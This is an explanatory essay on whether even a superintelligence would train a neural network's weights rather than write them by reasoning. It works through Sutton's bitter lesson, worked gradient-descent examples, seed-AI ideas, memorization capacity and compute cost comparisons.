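# The bitter-lesson argument that even a superintelligence would train its weights rather than write them

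## What is the bitter lesson, and what would it mean to write a network's weights by hand?

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that use more and more computation have repeatedly beaten systems into which researchers built their own knowledge. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, named it in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Some writers extend the claim to AI that improves itself. They argue that even a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, would get a better neural network by training it on data than by working out its numerical weights through reasoning.

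Those numbers are the network's weights, or parameters. A neural network is one large mathematical function. It takes in a sentence or a photograph as a list of numbers, multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed operation to each sum. The results go on to the next layer, and the process repeats until the network produces an output. Engineers call one run from input to output a forward pass. Adjusting the weights changes what the network computes.

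Networks differ enormously in size. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, a February 2026 guide to a teaching program, builds a small working language model with 4,192 weights. V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. A person writing one weight per second would need about 50,000 years to write down all of V4-Pro's weights.

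### One neuron, two ways to set it

The smallest useful case is a single artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b, the bias, is a third adjustable number that counts as a weight too. An output above 0.5 means yes and anything else means no. The task is the logical AND: yes if both inputs are 1, no in the other three cases.

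A designer, meaning whoever or whatever chooses weights by reasoning, can give the two inputs equal weights, say 1 each, because they matter equally. The weighted inputs then add up to 0, 1 or 2, and only the 2 should clear the threshold. Any b between −1.5 and −0.5, such as −1, does that. These are written weights, which come from reasoning about what the network should compute, with no fitting to data.

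Gradient descent instead starts from an arbitrary setting, such as w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and b = 0, which makes the neuron copy its first input. The neuron is then wrong only for the input (1, 0), where it gives 1 instead of 0, an error of +1. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the overall error would grow if that weight went up a little. If the overall error is the average of the squared errors, a weight's entry is, apart from a constant factor, the average over the four cases of the error times the input which that weight multiplies. This is 1/4 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, since the second input was 0 in the one wrong case. It is also 1/4 for b, which multiplies a constant 1. Subtracting these amounts from the three weights completes the first step.

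| | w₁ | w₂ | b | Output for (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| After step 1 | 0.750 | 0 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.156 |
| After step 2 | 0.750 | 0.188 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.063 | 0.625 | 0.813 | 0.111 |
| After step 3 | 0.641 | 0.219 | −0.219 | −0.219 | 0 | 0.422 | 0.641 | 0.089 |
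| Written by hand | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |

The first step lowers the output for (1, 1) to exactly 0.5, which no longer counts as a yes. The second step fixes this, mostly by raising w₂, and after the third step all four answers are right. With further steps, the weights would settle at 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25. The calculation uses only four examples with their right answers, not the definition of AND.

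The written weights in the bottom row of the table answer every case correctly, but their squared error is as large as that of the neuron that copied its first input. This is because squared error penalizes an output of −1 even though it is well within the "no" range. Gradient descent reduces the error measure that people choose, which is only a proxy for what they want.

Training means setting weights by gradient descent on data or on experience. Larger networks use the same arithmetic, but more of it. Karpathy's program starts from random weights and a file of about 32,000 first names. At each step it takes one name, runs the network forward to predict each next letter, and computes an error that is higher the less probability the network gave to the correct letters. One backward pass through the calculation then gives the gradient for all 4,192 weights, and the program adjusts each weight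 slightly to reduce the error. Over 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the error falls from roughly 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37. By then the network produces plausible new names such as "kamon" and "karia".

Large language models go through the same loop with far more text. *The Big Picture*, by the blogger haiqwa, gives a count of 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for V4-Pro. This stage produces a pretrained model, which continues documents but does not yet hold conversations. To turn it into a chatbot, companies train it further, first on selected conversations and then on its own answers, scored by people or programs. The training recipe is everything people choose for this process (the architecture, data, objective, and exact update rule and its settings), and running the process produces the weights.

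### Sutton's lesson

Sutton's essay starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case building their own knowledge of chess or speech into a program is one of the few ways to improve it. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better. Sutton grants that relying on knowledge and relying on computation need not conflict, but he finds that they do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, and because built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

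The evidence comes from four fields. In chess, most researchers had worked on programs that drew on human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Researchers who had favoured the human-based approach objected that this was brute force and not how people play. Go followed the same course twenty years later, though its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation, and deep learning has since come to rely even more on computation and less on human knowledge. Computer vision programs once looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or hand-designed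 local features. Modern networks have dropped these and keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and a few assumptions about which changes to an image make no difference.

Other writers dispute how cleanly the record supports the lesson, and people did build convolution into the architecture themselves. But they left the contents of the filters to training.

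Sutton draws two conclusions. The first is that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. (Gradient descent is also a search in a broad sense, since it tries settings of the weights and moves towards those that score better.) The second is that what minds think about, such as space, objects and other agents, is endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe it and build in only methods that can find good approximations themselves. Sutton wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

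The essay is about human researchers and their projects, and it doesn't mention superintelligence or writing weights by hand. Its argument from complexity applies to a superintelligence more easily than its argument from falling prices. The world is as complicated for a superintelligence to model as for anyone else, but next year's chips don't help it if it is deciding how to use the computers it already has.

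### The AI that rewrites its own code

An older view of machine self-improvement suggests the opposite. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) recounts that in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined machines that improve the machinery that improves them. The Gödel machine, a later and stricter design, changes its own program only after proving that the change is useful. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) gave the name "seed AI" to an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". LessWrong's *Seed AI* briefly defines such a system as one that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human involvement.

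Yudkowsky describes how an AI's grasp of its own code might deepen. At first the AI can only make its code more efficient without changing what the code does, much like an optimizing compiler. Later it can invent and test new algorithms. At the most advanced stage it can work from an abstract understanding of intelligence down to its own source code and stored data, and so add a new mental process that fits with the rest.

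This reflects Yudkowsky's view of evolution as design-and-test without intelligence. Evolution can hardly ever make two changes that help together but harm separately, whereas human engineers routinely plan such changes. Since the goal is to build an intelligence, he asks, "Why use unintelligent design-and-test?" Sutton in effect answers that the unintelligent procedure, given enough computation, finds things the intelligent designer cannot put in. Yudkowsky did accept that neural networks can learn any problem where small improvements lead to larger ones and there is enough computing power, but he expected general intelligence to need much more deliberate construction.

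A trained network does not fit the seed AI picture well, because so little of what it can do is in its source code. Karpathy's entire program for training and using a network is 200 lines long. If the file of names it trains on is replaced with a file of city names, the same 200 lines produce a network that invents city names. Large models need much more engineering for speed and scale, but the core algorithm is the same. So a language model that read its own source code would find instructions for multiplying, adding and training, and next to nothing about grammar or chemistry. Anything it has learned about those subjects is in the weights, which have no comments, variable names or parts with stated purposes.

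Karpathy had offered a different comparison in the essay "Software 2.0" (2017). In a passage that Willison (2022) quotes, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, and training compiles them into the finished network, as a compiler turns a programmer's text into an executable file. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler translates instructions that somebody has written out in full, while training fills in many details that nobody has specified. Karpathy described coding directly in weights as "kind of hard (I tried)", in a line that Boykis (2017) reproduces in *Data ex machina*.

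### What a self-improving AI could change

Recursive self-improvement has meanwhile become a practical aim. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that recursively self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared" (reported in Der Spiegel, 2026). The term "recursive self-improvement" covers several different activities. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) sorts them by what the system alters: its parameters, its training data, its objective, its architecture or its code as a whole. For the bitter-lesson argument, it is more useful to divide them slightly differently and also separate activities by how the weights change, if they change at all.

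An AI can improve the tools around the model without changing the weights. It can write itself better prompts, keep notes, or rewrite the program that calls the model and carries out its commands. The drawback is that a prompt is gone once the task changes, as Fan, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*.

A model can also work on its training data by setting itself problems, grading its attempts and training on the good ones. Weston and Foerster describe model-generated data and models that judge answers as standard building blocks of the leading systems. In this process, gradient descent still makes the changes to the weights.

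The same holds when an AI rewrites the training code or the architecture, for example by finding a better update rule or a better arrangement of layers. This is the closest modern counterpart to the seed AI, since the AI is editing readable source code. But a new architecture still starts with weights that can do nothing useful until they are trained.

Finally, an AI can change the weights directly, by reading the numbers and replacing them. Composing a network from scratch this way produces written weights, as with the AND neuron, while changing chosen numbers in a trained network is weight editing. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-WSP* that language models had until then changed their own weights only indirectly, through data, code or training. The direct route was named weight-space programming in November 2026, and in it a language model reads, writes and edits another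 network's weights without gradient descent.

Some cases are borderline. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, traces machines that modify weights back to a 1991 design in which one network sets the quickly changing weights of another. By 1993 there was a version in which a network modifies its own weights. Neither counts as writing weights in the sense meant here. In the 1991 design, the first network had learned by gradient descent which changes to make, so the changes still came from training. A designer who proposes many edits, tests each one and keeps the best is a harder case, because this combines reasoning with search.

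According to the bitter-lesson argument, a designer who sets weights by reasoning, however intelligent, will end up with a worse network than one who trains them. The argument covers only this direct route, not how much an AI could gain from better data, training code or tools, so someone who accepts it can still expect self-improvement to be very fast.

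## Why would the lesson hold for a designer smarter than any human?

Sutton drew the lesson from what happened to human researchers, so extending it to a superintelligence takes a few more steps. Put as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. For about 70 years, general methods that use more computation have beaten systems into which researchers built their own knowledge.
2. A designer who sets weights by reasoning is building in knowledge, while one who trains them is using a general method.
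3. Whatever made built-in knowledge lose in the past will still make it lose when the designer is a superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence reasons on computers, so any computation it spends on working out weights is computation it could have spent on training.

Conclusion: with a given amount of computation, a superintelligence would get a better network by training it than by writing its weights.

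The third premise is the doubtful one. A long run of defeats for hand-designed methods is a reason to expect another only if the cause is still there, and people have suggested at least three causes. One is that the supply of researchers grew slowly while computation grew exponentially. Another is that the content of a capable mind is too large and irregular for anyone to write down. A third is that knowledge of the world has to come from data, however clever the designer is. Any of these could explain why human researchers' hand-designed methods lost, so the record alone doesn't settle which of them mattered, but they have different implications for a superintelligence.

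The other premises depend on these explanations to different degrees. The first is a historical claim, and whether it is true doesn't depend on the cause. The second is most convincing for weights full of irregular detail, like those of a language model, and least convincing for something like the AND neuron, where the designer needed only a definition. The fourth doesn't rely on history, but it does require comparing how much a network improves from an hour of computation spent thinking about its weights with how much it improves from the same hour spent on training.

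### Researchers who multiply with the hardware

Sutton's argument from the falling price of computation depends on researchers' labour being scarce. If, for example, the available computation doubled every two years and the number of researchers grew by 5% a year, then after 20 years there would be about 1,000 times as much computation but less than three times as many researchers. An approach that improves with researchers' hours could be very productive per hour and still fall far behind one that improves with computation. The forum essay *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* describes the result as a cycle in which researchers make their architectures steadily more complicated until a simpler, more general model displaces them, replacing human effort with automated optimization that cheaper computation has made affordable.

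If this is the whole explanation, the only problem with built-in knowledge is that too few people are available to build it in, and AIs that do research would end that shortage. Dwarkesh Patel put this to Sutton in a September 2025 episode of his podcast, *Richard Sutton*. Patel took the lesson to be that "artisanal" tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than computation, and Sutton agreed. Patel then supposed that AGI had arrived (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do). Researchers would then be programs running on chips, so their number would grow as fast as computation. With "millions of AI researchers", he suggested, it might make sense to have them work on good old-fashioned AI, the hand-written rules and symbols that deep learning displaced.

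Sutton at first resisted the question. He said that if general methods had already produced an AGI, "Then we're done", and that if the AGIs were not superhuman, the knowledge they passed on would not be superhuman either. Patel answered that there are degrees of superhuman. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could beat any human player, and its successor AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time. Sutton replied that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by learning only from experience, without human knowledge. He asked why anyone would bring in the expertise of other agents when learning from experience had worked so well. Patel agreed about AlphaZero, but asked whether adding complexity by hand would still be a mistake with trillions of AI researchers. Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it need not apply to the next 70 years.

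Sutton's objections leave Patel's question open. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though the engineers who built it could not have, so designers can make something that plays better than they do. The AlphaZero reply is about human knowledge, and a superintelligence would presumably understand Go much better than the people whose games AlphaGo learned from. AlphaGo and AlphaZero also both got their weights from gradient descent, so AlphaZero's success is no evidence about written weights.

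Earlier in the interview, Sutton also suggested a psychological cause, which he called speculation. Researchers could start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but in practice they become attached to the knowledge-based approach and stay with it. There is no obvious reason a superintelligence would have this weakness.

*Tomas B.'s Shortform* took up Patel's question and imagined a world that could finally afford "three billion philosophers writing lisp predicates" (Lisp was the favourite programming language of early AI). One commenter estimated that a machine learning researcher on $1 million a year costs about as much as 30 H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres. An AGI could probably do the same work on much less hardware, so some ways of saving computation through extra research, too expensive today, would become worthwhile. The commenter expected machine learning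 to become more labour-intensive, with many more finicky special cases. Another commenter objected that the new labour would still be more useful in deep learning, because if there is enough of it to bring hand-built AI up to human level, there is probably enough to take deep learning to superintelligence.

Both could be right. Let C be the computation a superintelligence has and s the share it uses for reasoning about weights. Reasoning gets sC and training gets (1 − s)C, so when C doubles, both double. This removes the difference in growth rates that decided the outcome in the invented numbers. The labour explanation therefore no longer favours training, but it doesn't favour writing weights either, because abundant reasoning can also improve training recipes. Training keeps its lead only if reasoning is bad at producing what the weights have to contain, or has no access to it.

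### Can anyone write down what a capable network contains?

A user called Random Developer argued in the Tomas B. discussion that the content itself is the obstacle, because the inputs that matter, such as images and sound, are huge arrays of unlabelled numbers. A 4K photograph has about 8.3 million pixels with three colour values each, or nearly 25 million numbers, and Random Developer challenged the reader to write a Lisp function that counts the palm trees in one. Categories are fuzzy and there will always be surprises, so any function that does the job will also be an enormous, unreadable array of numbers. Random Developer allowed that a large team of superintelligent programmers might, with enormous effort, hard-code enough knowledge to make a chatbot. But the chatbot would be helpless against anyone who led it into situations unlike those its makers had prepared for.

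This is an argument against classical AI, with its rules and exact categories, and only part of it applies to written weights. A network can represent degrees and probabilities whether a designer or gradient descent chose its weights. A commenter similarly argued that fuzziness alone can't stop a designer from reasoning about how inputs should map to outputs, since there may be mathematics that handles fuzziness. For example, a trained network might add numbers using a collection of rough tricks, and an analyst might notice a better collection that training missed. The commenter also raised other possible problems, such as a mechanism that plays a part in so many situations that changing it does damage elsewhere, or one that involves too many dimensions for anyone to reason about. Writing weights might also work but never be as efficient as training.

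The hard part of writing the weights is deciding what the numbers should be. Size alone is a small obstacle, since a computer can write a file as long as V4-Pro's weights within hours. If the content were regular, a designer could derive it from a few principles and have a program fill in the rest. So the content explanation works only if the content has no such short description and the designer has to settle a vast number of details separately.

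A superintelligence would presumably know most of these details already, but perhaps only in the way people know what a palm tree looks like. Nearly everyone can recognize one without being able to explain how they do it. If the superintelligence is itself a trained network, its knowledge is in weights that it can use but may not be able to read.

Another participant thought the content was more manageable than this, because the world's complexity, though very high in total, breaks up into fairly simple parts for a particular task. A designer therefore never has to hold all of it in mind. This participant also preferred the labour explanation because it is simpler. It accounts for the record with slow-growing labour and fast-growing computation, and needs no special assumptions about the world or about minds. This is a fair challenge to extending the lesson, because if labour explains everything,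 we can learn almost nothing from the record about what a superintelligence should do.

LessWrong users had debated a similar question in April 2023, when DragonGod (2023), in *Is "Recursive Self-Improvement" Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?*, asked whether the seed AI idea still applied. DragonGod thought it mostly didn't, because a search-like process selects a large model's weights, nobody designs them, and they aren't divided into separate modules as good software is. An AI might eventually reorganize its own mind into such modules, but DragonGod expected this only well after AI had become dangerous or had transformed the world in other ways. A commenter explained that the older idea was for an AI to improve its code, which is relatively simple, without having to deal with its data, which is irreducibly complicated, whereas a neural network mixes the two together in its weights.

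One doubter compared predicting the effect of a weight edit to predicting how a protein folds. Another thought that building AI by hand only required enough intelligence, since human designers have small working memories and little time, and nobody knows whether larger models share those limits. A further comment suggested that over a short sprint, a stock of handmade improvements might do as well as a method that scales better in the long run. In that case, an AI could make a lot of progress by hand without refuting the bitter lesson.

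The most careful defender of the lesson in the thread accepted that there may be more efficient ways to do what deep learning does, but doubted that predicting the results of weight edits would take less computation than training the model towards the desired behaviour. This is the comparison in the fourth premise, and the commenter gave no figures to support the judgement.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, reached a similar view from an analogy with software. He was responding to a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had read and edited the weights of other networks. Language models can now write machine instructions directly or tweak a binary (an executable file). Goedecke calls this an impressive trick, but says programmers still do better to write source code and compile it. He thinks ordinary training is likewise still the best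 way to change a model's weights, and that AI will help AI research by improving training. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, also expected recursive improvement to come from AIs improving their own training processes.

Goedecke's analogy with compilers is a good guide to current practice, but it shows less about a superintelligence. Programmers stopped writing machine code by hand largely because compilers save labour, and that reason is weaker for a designer with millions of AI workers.

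Weights differ from binaries in two further ways. As with Karpathy's "Software 2.0" comparison, nobody has written out most of what the weights contain, so writing them is harder than writing machine code. But compiling a program usually takes minutes, while training a large model from scratch takes weeks or months, so a small direct patch is more attractive for a network than for ordinary software.

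### Knowledge that has to come from data

Reasoning alone cannot establish some facts, because they could have been otherwise. The Korean word for tree is *namu*, and a mind that had never encountered the language could not deduce it. Languages, maps and medical textbooks are full of facts like this.

Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that powerful cognition comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data, and that an image network differs from a language model mostly in its data. Pope also lists methods people had tried to improve performance, including giving networks edit access to their own weights, and says these mostly don't work very well. The list gives no details of the weight-editing attempts and is more than three years old.

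Pope makes a related case from evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Each generation of animals learns throughout its life, he writes, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies. Humans became much better than other species at passing knowledge on. Their brains and ways of learning may not have changed much, Pope writes, but each generation had far more and far better material to learn from, which he calls a "data-driven singularity". This is a plausible account of why people progressed so fast, but nobody in human history could edit a brain directly, so there is no record of how well direct editing would have worked.

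Language shows the dependence on data most clearly, but it also makes the history harder to interpret. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) separates a hard reading of the lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. Rogers asks whose knowledge this means. Approaches built on linguists' knowledge did lose, and the speech recognition researcher Frederick Jelinek used to joke that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. But the people who wrote the training texts put an enormous amount of knowledge into language models. If computation alone explained the models' success, it would be odd that scaling needs more data too, or that models do worse on material unlike what they trained on.

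Rogers doesn't think models can escape this by generating their own text. Synthetic examples can teach a model what a summary or an answer looks like, but the facts and the patterns of language have to keep coming from people. So Rogers considers games a poor analogy for language. In a game, a program can keep producing new information by playing itself, because the rules determine who won.

Sutton similarly told Patel that large language models both use massive computation and put in lots of human knowledge, and he found it an interesting question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

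The argument about weights depends on how the knowledge gets in. Linguists wrote theirs into programs as rules, whereas a network acquires the knowledge in web pages and books through training. This fits the second premise well, but the need for data rules out only a designer who has never observed the world, and leaves open how the facts get into the weights. A superintelligence that had read everything people have written would already have the facts about Korean, and might in principle write weights that contain them without any gradient descent. Whether it could do so in practice depends on limits of information and computation that apply to any designer.

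Coded rules may work better than training when data are scarce. A commenter in the Tomas B. discussion pointed out that Newton's laws, written as code, would do much better than a neural network shown 10,000 examples of planetary positions. The commenter thought that robots and AI systems that have to learn on the job might also benefit from coded rules that have been shown to work on a few examples.

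Random Developer, who used to work in robotics, drew the opposite conclusion from that field. Even the most basic hand-written methods for handling objects in a cluttered room required a lot of linear algebra and calculus, and learned models now easily do things that frustrated people with PhDs for years. Planetary motion may be the exception. Newton's laws also came from observations, but in that case someone found a principle short enough to write down.

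### What the chess and Go record supports

The first premise should not go unchallenged. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 is one of Sutton's main examples, but Michael Nielsen, who writes as an interested outsider to the field, thinks it supports the lesson less clearly than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from deep knowledge of chess.

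One feature concerned rooks, which are worth more on a file (a column of the board) with no pawn in the way. If the pawn in the way could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the bonus for an open file. Its engineers considered this detail critical in the second game of the match. Experts had worked out many of the other features by studying games that the machine's predecessors lost. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, as much a triumph of expert knowledge as of search.

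AlphaZero is a better example for Sutton. It began with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, had no hand-made features, and quickly learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. Nielsen grants this, but guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence. His main complaint is that Sutton calls general methods "ultimately" the most effective, which could mean in 5 years or in 100. A superintelligence that wants a better network next month, with the computers it has now, could accept that the lesson holds in the long run and still use another method.

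The informal forum post *The 'Bitter Lesson' is Wrong* criticizes researchers for abandoning useful methods as soon as scaling catches up with them, when they could combine the two. Its example is quicksort, a sorting algorithm that programmers in practice pair with another algorithm for short lists. AlphaGo combined trained networks, which judged positions and suggested moves, with Monte Carlo tree search, a human-designed procedure for exploring promising lines of play. AlphaZero kept this division of labour. The developers of the chess program Stockfish reached a similar combination by replacing their hand-written evaluation of positions with a learned one and keeping their hand-built search.

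These programs allow a rough test of the three explanations. The need for outside data can't be why learning won in chess, because the rules already determine the value of every position and AlphaZero generated its own games. Scarce labour fits better, since each of Deep Blue's features took somebody's time. The content explanation has some support, because people still write the search procedure, whose core fits on a page, while training has taken over the evaluation, which takes thousands of small judgements to do well. But scarce labour explains this division almost as well, because a short procedure is also quicker to write. A designer who understood chess far better than any grandmaster might write a much better evaluation than Deep Blue's, but we can't test this from the record so far because all the designers were human.

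Outside games, human understanding has done very well in some fields. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. A language model asked for a calculator will also write code for one rather than train a network. Nielsen thinks that excluding these examples from AI just defines AI as whatever is difficult to do with hand-written methods. He also says that better algorithms have brought far more progress in factoring large integers than faster chips have.

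He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, a way of simulating the forces between particles. Cranmer says traditional deep learning is close to hopeless there unless researchers build the known symmetries into the network. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the lesson applies more in fields where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. If that is right, the first premise holds much better for conversation and counting palm trees than for adding two numbers, because the designer can state the whole procedure for addition exactly.

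## Could reasoning supply what data and gradients supply?

Training gets facts about the world from data and uses gradients to turn them into weights. A designer who writes the weights directly has to replace both. The designer must already have the facts and must be able to turn them into weights without too much computation. A superintelligence that needed a thousand times as much computation to do this without gradients would do better to train.

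### The information that weights hold

Facts that could have been otherwise, like the Korean word for tree, can be measured in bits. A list of 100 coin tosses contains 100 bits, one for each toss, so a superintelligence that has seen neither the list nor anything connected with it has 1 chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of reproducing it. For a network to recall the list, either training or a designer has to get those bits from the list into the weights.

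Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much random data a network can store. They trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each one of 2,048 symbols, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. A network can predict such sequences only by memorizing them. The researchers measured how much a network had stored by how much its predictions shortened a compressed copy of the sequences. Networks memorized small collections completely, but with larger ones the total stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per weight. Each weight took up 16 bits of memory, and doubling that to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

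The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight from a similar test with random labels. At these two rates, the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro could hold roughly 160 or 720 gigabytes. Both totals are extrapolations, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity on networks of at most 20 million weights. The totals also reflect what gradient descent stored, so a clever designer might pack in more.

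A designer might not have to choose that many bits one by one. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorized individual passages until they were full, then began to rely more on patterns that many passages share. A pattern can have a short description even if it affects millions of weights. The capacity figures limit how much arbitrary content a model can store, but they don't measure how much of a large model's content is arbitrary.

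A superintelligence that is itself a trained network could write much of this content from memory, but that content would have come from an earlier training run. It couldn't fill a much larger network this way, because the same kind of limit applies to its own weights. For the rest, it would have to consult data, and how much depends on how much it can learn from each observation.

### Learning from very little data

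Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* describes people with an average IQ of 140 who learn a lot from little data. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a grid. After years of work, they have two main theories, one of which treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour that theory over its rival. By the fifth grid, physicists see almost exactly what they expected.

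Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. But he accepts that one bit of evidence cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Even a perfect reasoner choosing among a million equally likely hypotheses would therefore need about 20 bits.

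In a 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist objected that observations also have to be suited to the question. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder, so no webcam could detect the attraction. The motion in the video also fits simpler explanations, such as the ground pulling equally on everything or the camera being on an accelerating spaceship. More frames soon stop helping because they repeat what earlier ones showed. The physicist's own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer-generated without using Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity.

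Commenters defended Yudkowsky by arguing that he had only put relativity among the hypotheses, and that for a superintelligence it might be about as simple as Newton's theory. That reading of the passage is fair, but a designer has to choose actual values for the weights, so having the right answer on a list of candidates isn't enough.

The limit of one bit matters more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A law of physics is short, so a few well-chosen observations might pick it out. Vocabulary is arbitrary, but there may be less of it to learn than the size of training sets suggests. If a language had 50,000 words, each of which could have been any of 1,000 equally likely forms, its vocabulary would contain about 500,000 bits, or some 60 kilobytes. No reasoner could learn it from less, but a very good one might not need much more if it had the right sort of text. So a superintelligence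 would still need data, but plausibly far less than the 33 trillion tokens that went into V4-Pro.

### Why gradients are cheap

Gradients save computation because most of the calculation is shared across all the weights. For example, a network with two weights in a row multiplies its input x by w₁ to get h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get the output y. Its error is (y − t)², where t is the correct answer. With x = 2, w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0.5 and t = 1, the forward pass gives h = 6 and y = 3, so the error is 4.

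Backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, then works from the output back to the input:

- The error changes with y at a rate of 2(y − t) = 4.
- Multiplying this by h gives the gradient entry for w₂, which is 4 × 6 = 24.
- Multiplying it by w₂ gives the rate for h, which is 4 × 0.5 = 2.
- Multiplying that by x gives the gradient entry for w₁, which is 2 × 2 = 4.

The calculation for w₁ reused the rate for h instead of starting again from the output. In a deep network, every layer reuses the rates from the layer after it. For each token of training data, the forward pass does about one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass does about twice as much, because it needs one multiplication and one addition to find the weight's entry in the gradient, and the same again to pass a rate further back. The total is about 6 operations per weight for each token,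 2 forward and 4 backward.

The result applies to much more than neural networks. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that, by the Baur–Strassen theorem, computing the gradient of any function with a single output takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for the function itself. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6 and typically at 2 to 3. Computing the gradient this way takes extra memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values, such as h, until the backward pass needs them.

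The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to change each weight slightly in turn, run the network again and see how the error changes. For n weights this takes n + 1 runs, as Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*. Karpathy's teaching program has 4,192 weights, so each step would need 4,193 runs, while backpropagation takes about as much computation as three. Its one minute of training would take about a day. For V4-Pro, a single step would take 1.6 trillion runs.

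A designer who considers each weight separately has the same problem as someone who probes them one at a time. But a gradient only gives the effect of very small changes from the current setting, so training needs many steps. A designer who understands the task can go straight to a distant setting, as with the AND neuron.

### Sixty tokens of thought per weight

The operation counts allow a rough comparison between computation spent on thinking about weights and computation spent on training. Let N be the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, so that training costs about 6ND operations. A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. With D = 20N,

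training cost ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Now suppose the designer is a language model that also has N weights. Each token of its thought takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations. For the cost of training, it can produce

120N² ÷ 2N = 60N tokens

That is 60 tokens, or about two sentences, for every weight it must choose. If the designer has M weights instead of N, it gets 3D/M tokens per weight. This number depends only on the amount of training data and the size of the designer, not on the size of the new network.

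| Network | Training tokens per weight | Tokens of thought per weight, for a designer of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 20 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | about 21 | about 62 |
| A model at 100 training tokens per weight | 100 | 300 |
| Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights (2024) | 1,875 | 5,625 |

Morris and colleagues wrote in 2025 that contemporary language models were trained on at least 100 tokens per weight, and gave the figures for the 8-billion-weight model. V4-Pro is much closer to the old rule. The 5,625 tokens in the last row is a high number because the designer has only 8 billion weights. A designer that used 1.6 trillion weights for every token would get 28 tokens.

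Several simplifications in this calculation favour the designer. It leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Producing tokens one after another also uses chips less efficiently than training, which processes many tokens at once. The designer may also have to read training data. Reading a token takes a forward pass, so a designer of equal size that read the entire training set would use 2ND operations, a third of the operations needed for training, before it wrote anything. That would leave it 40 of its 60 tokens per weight.

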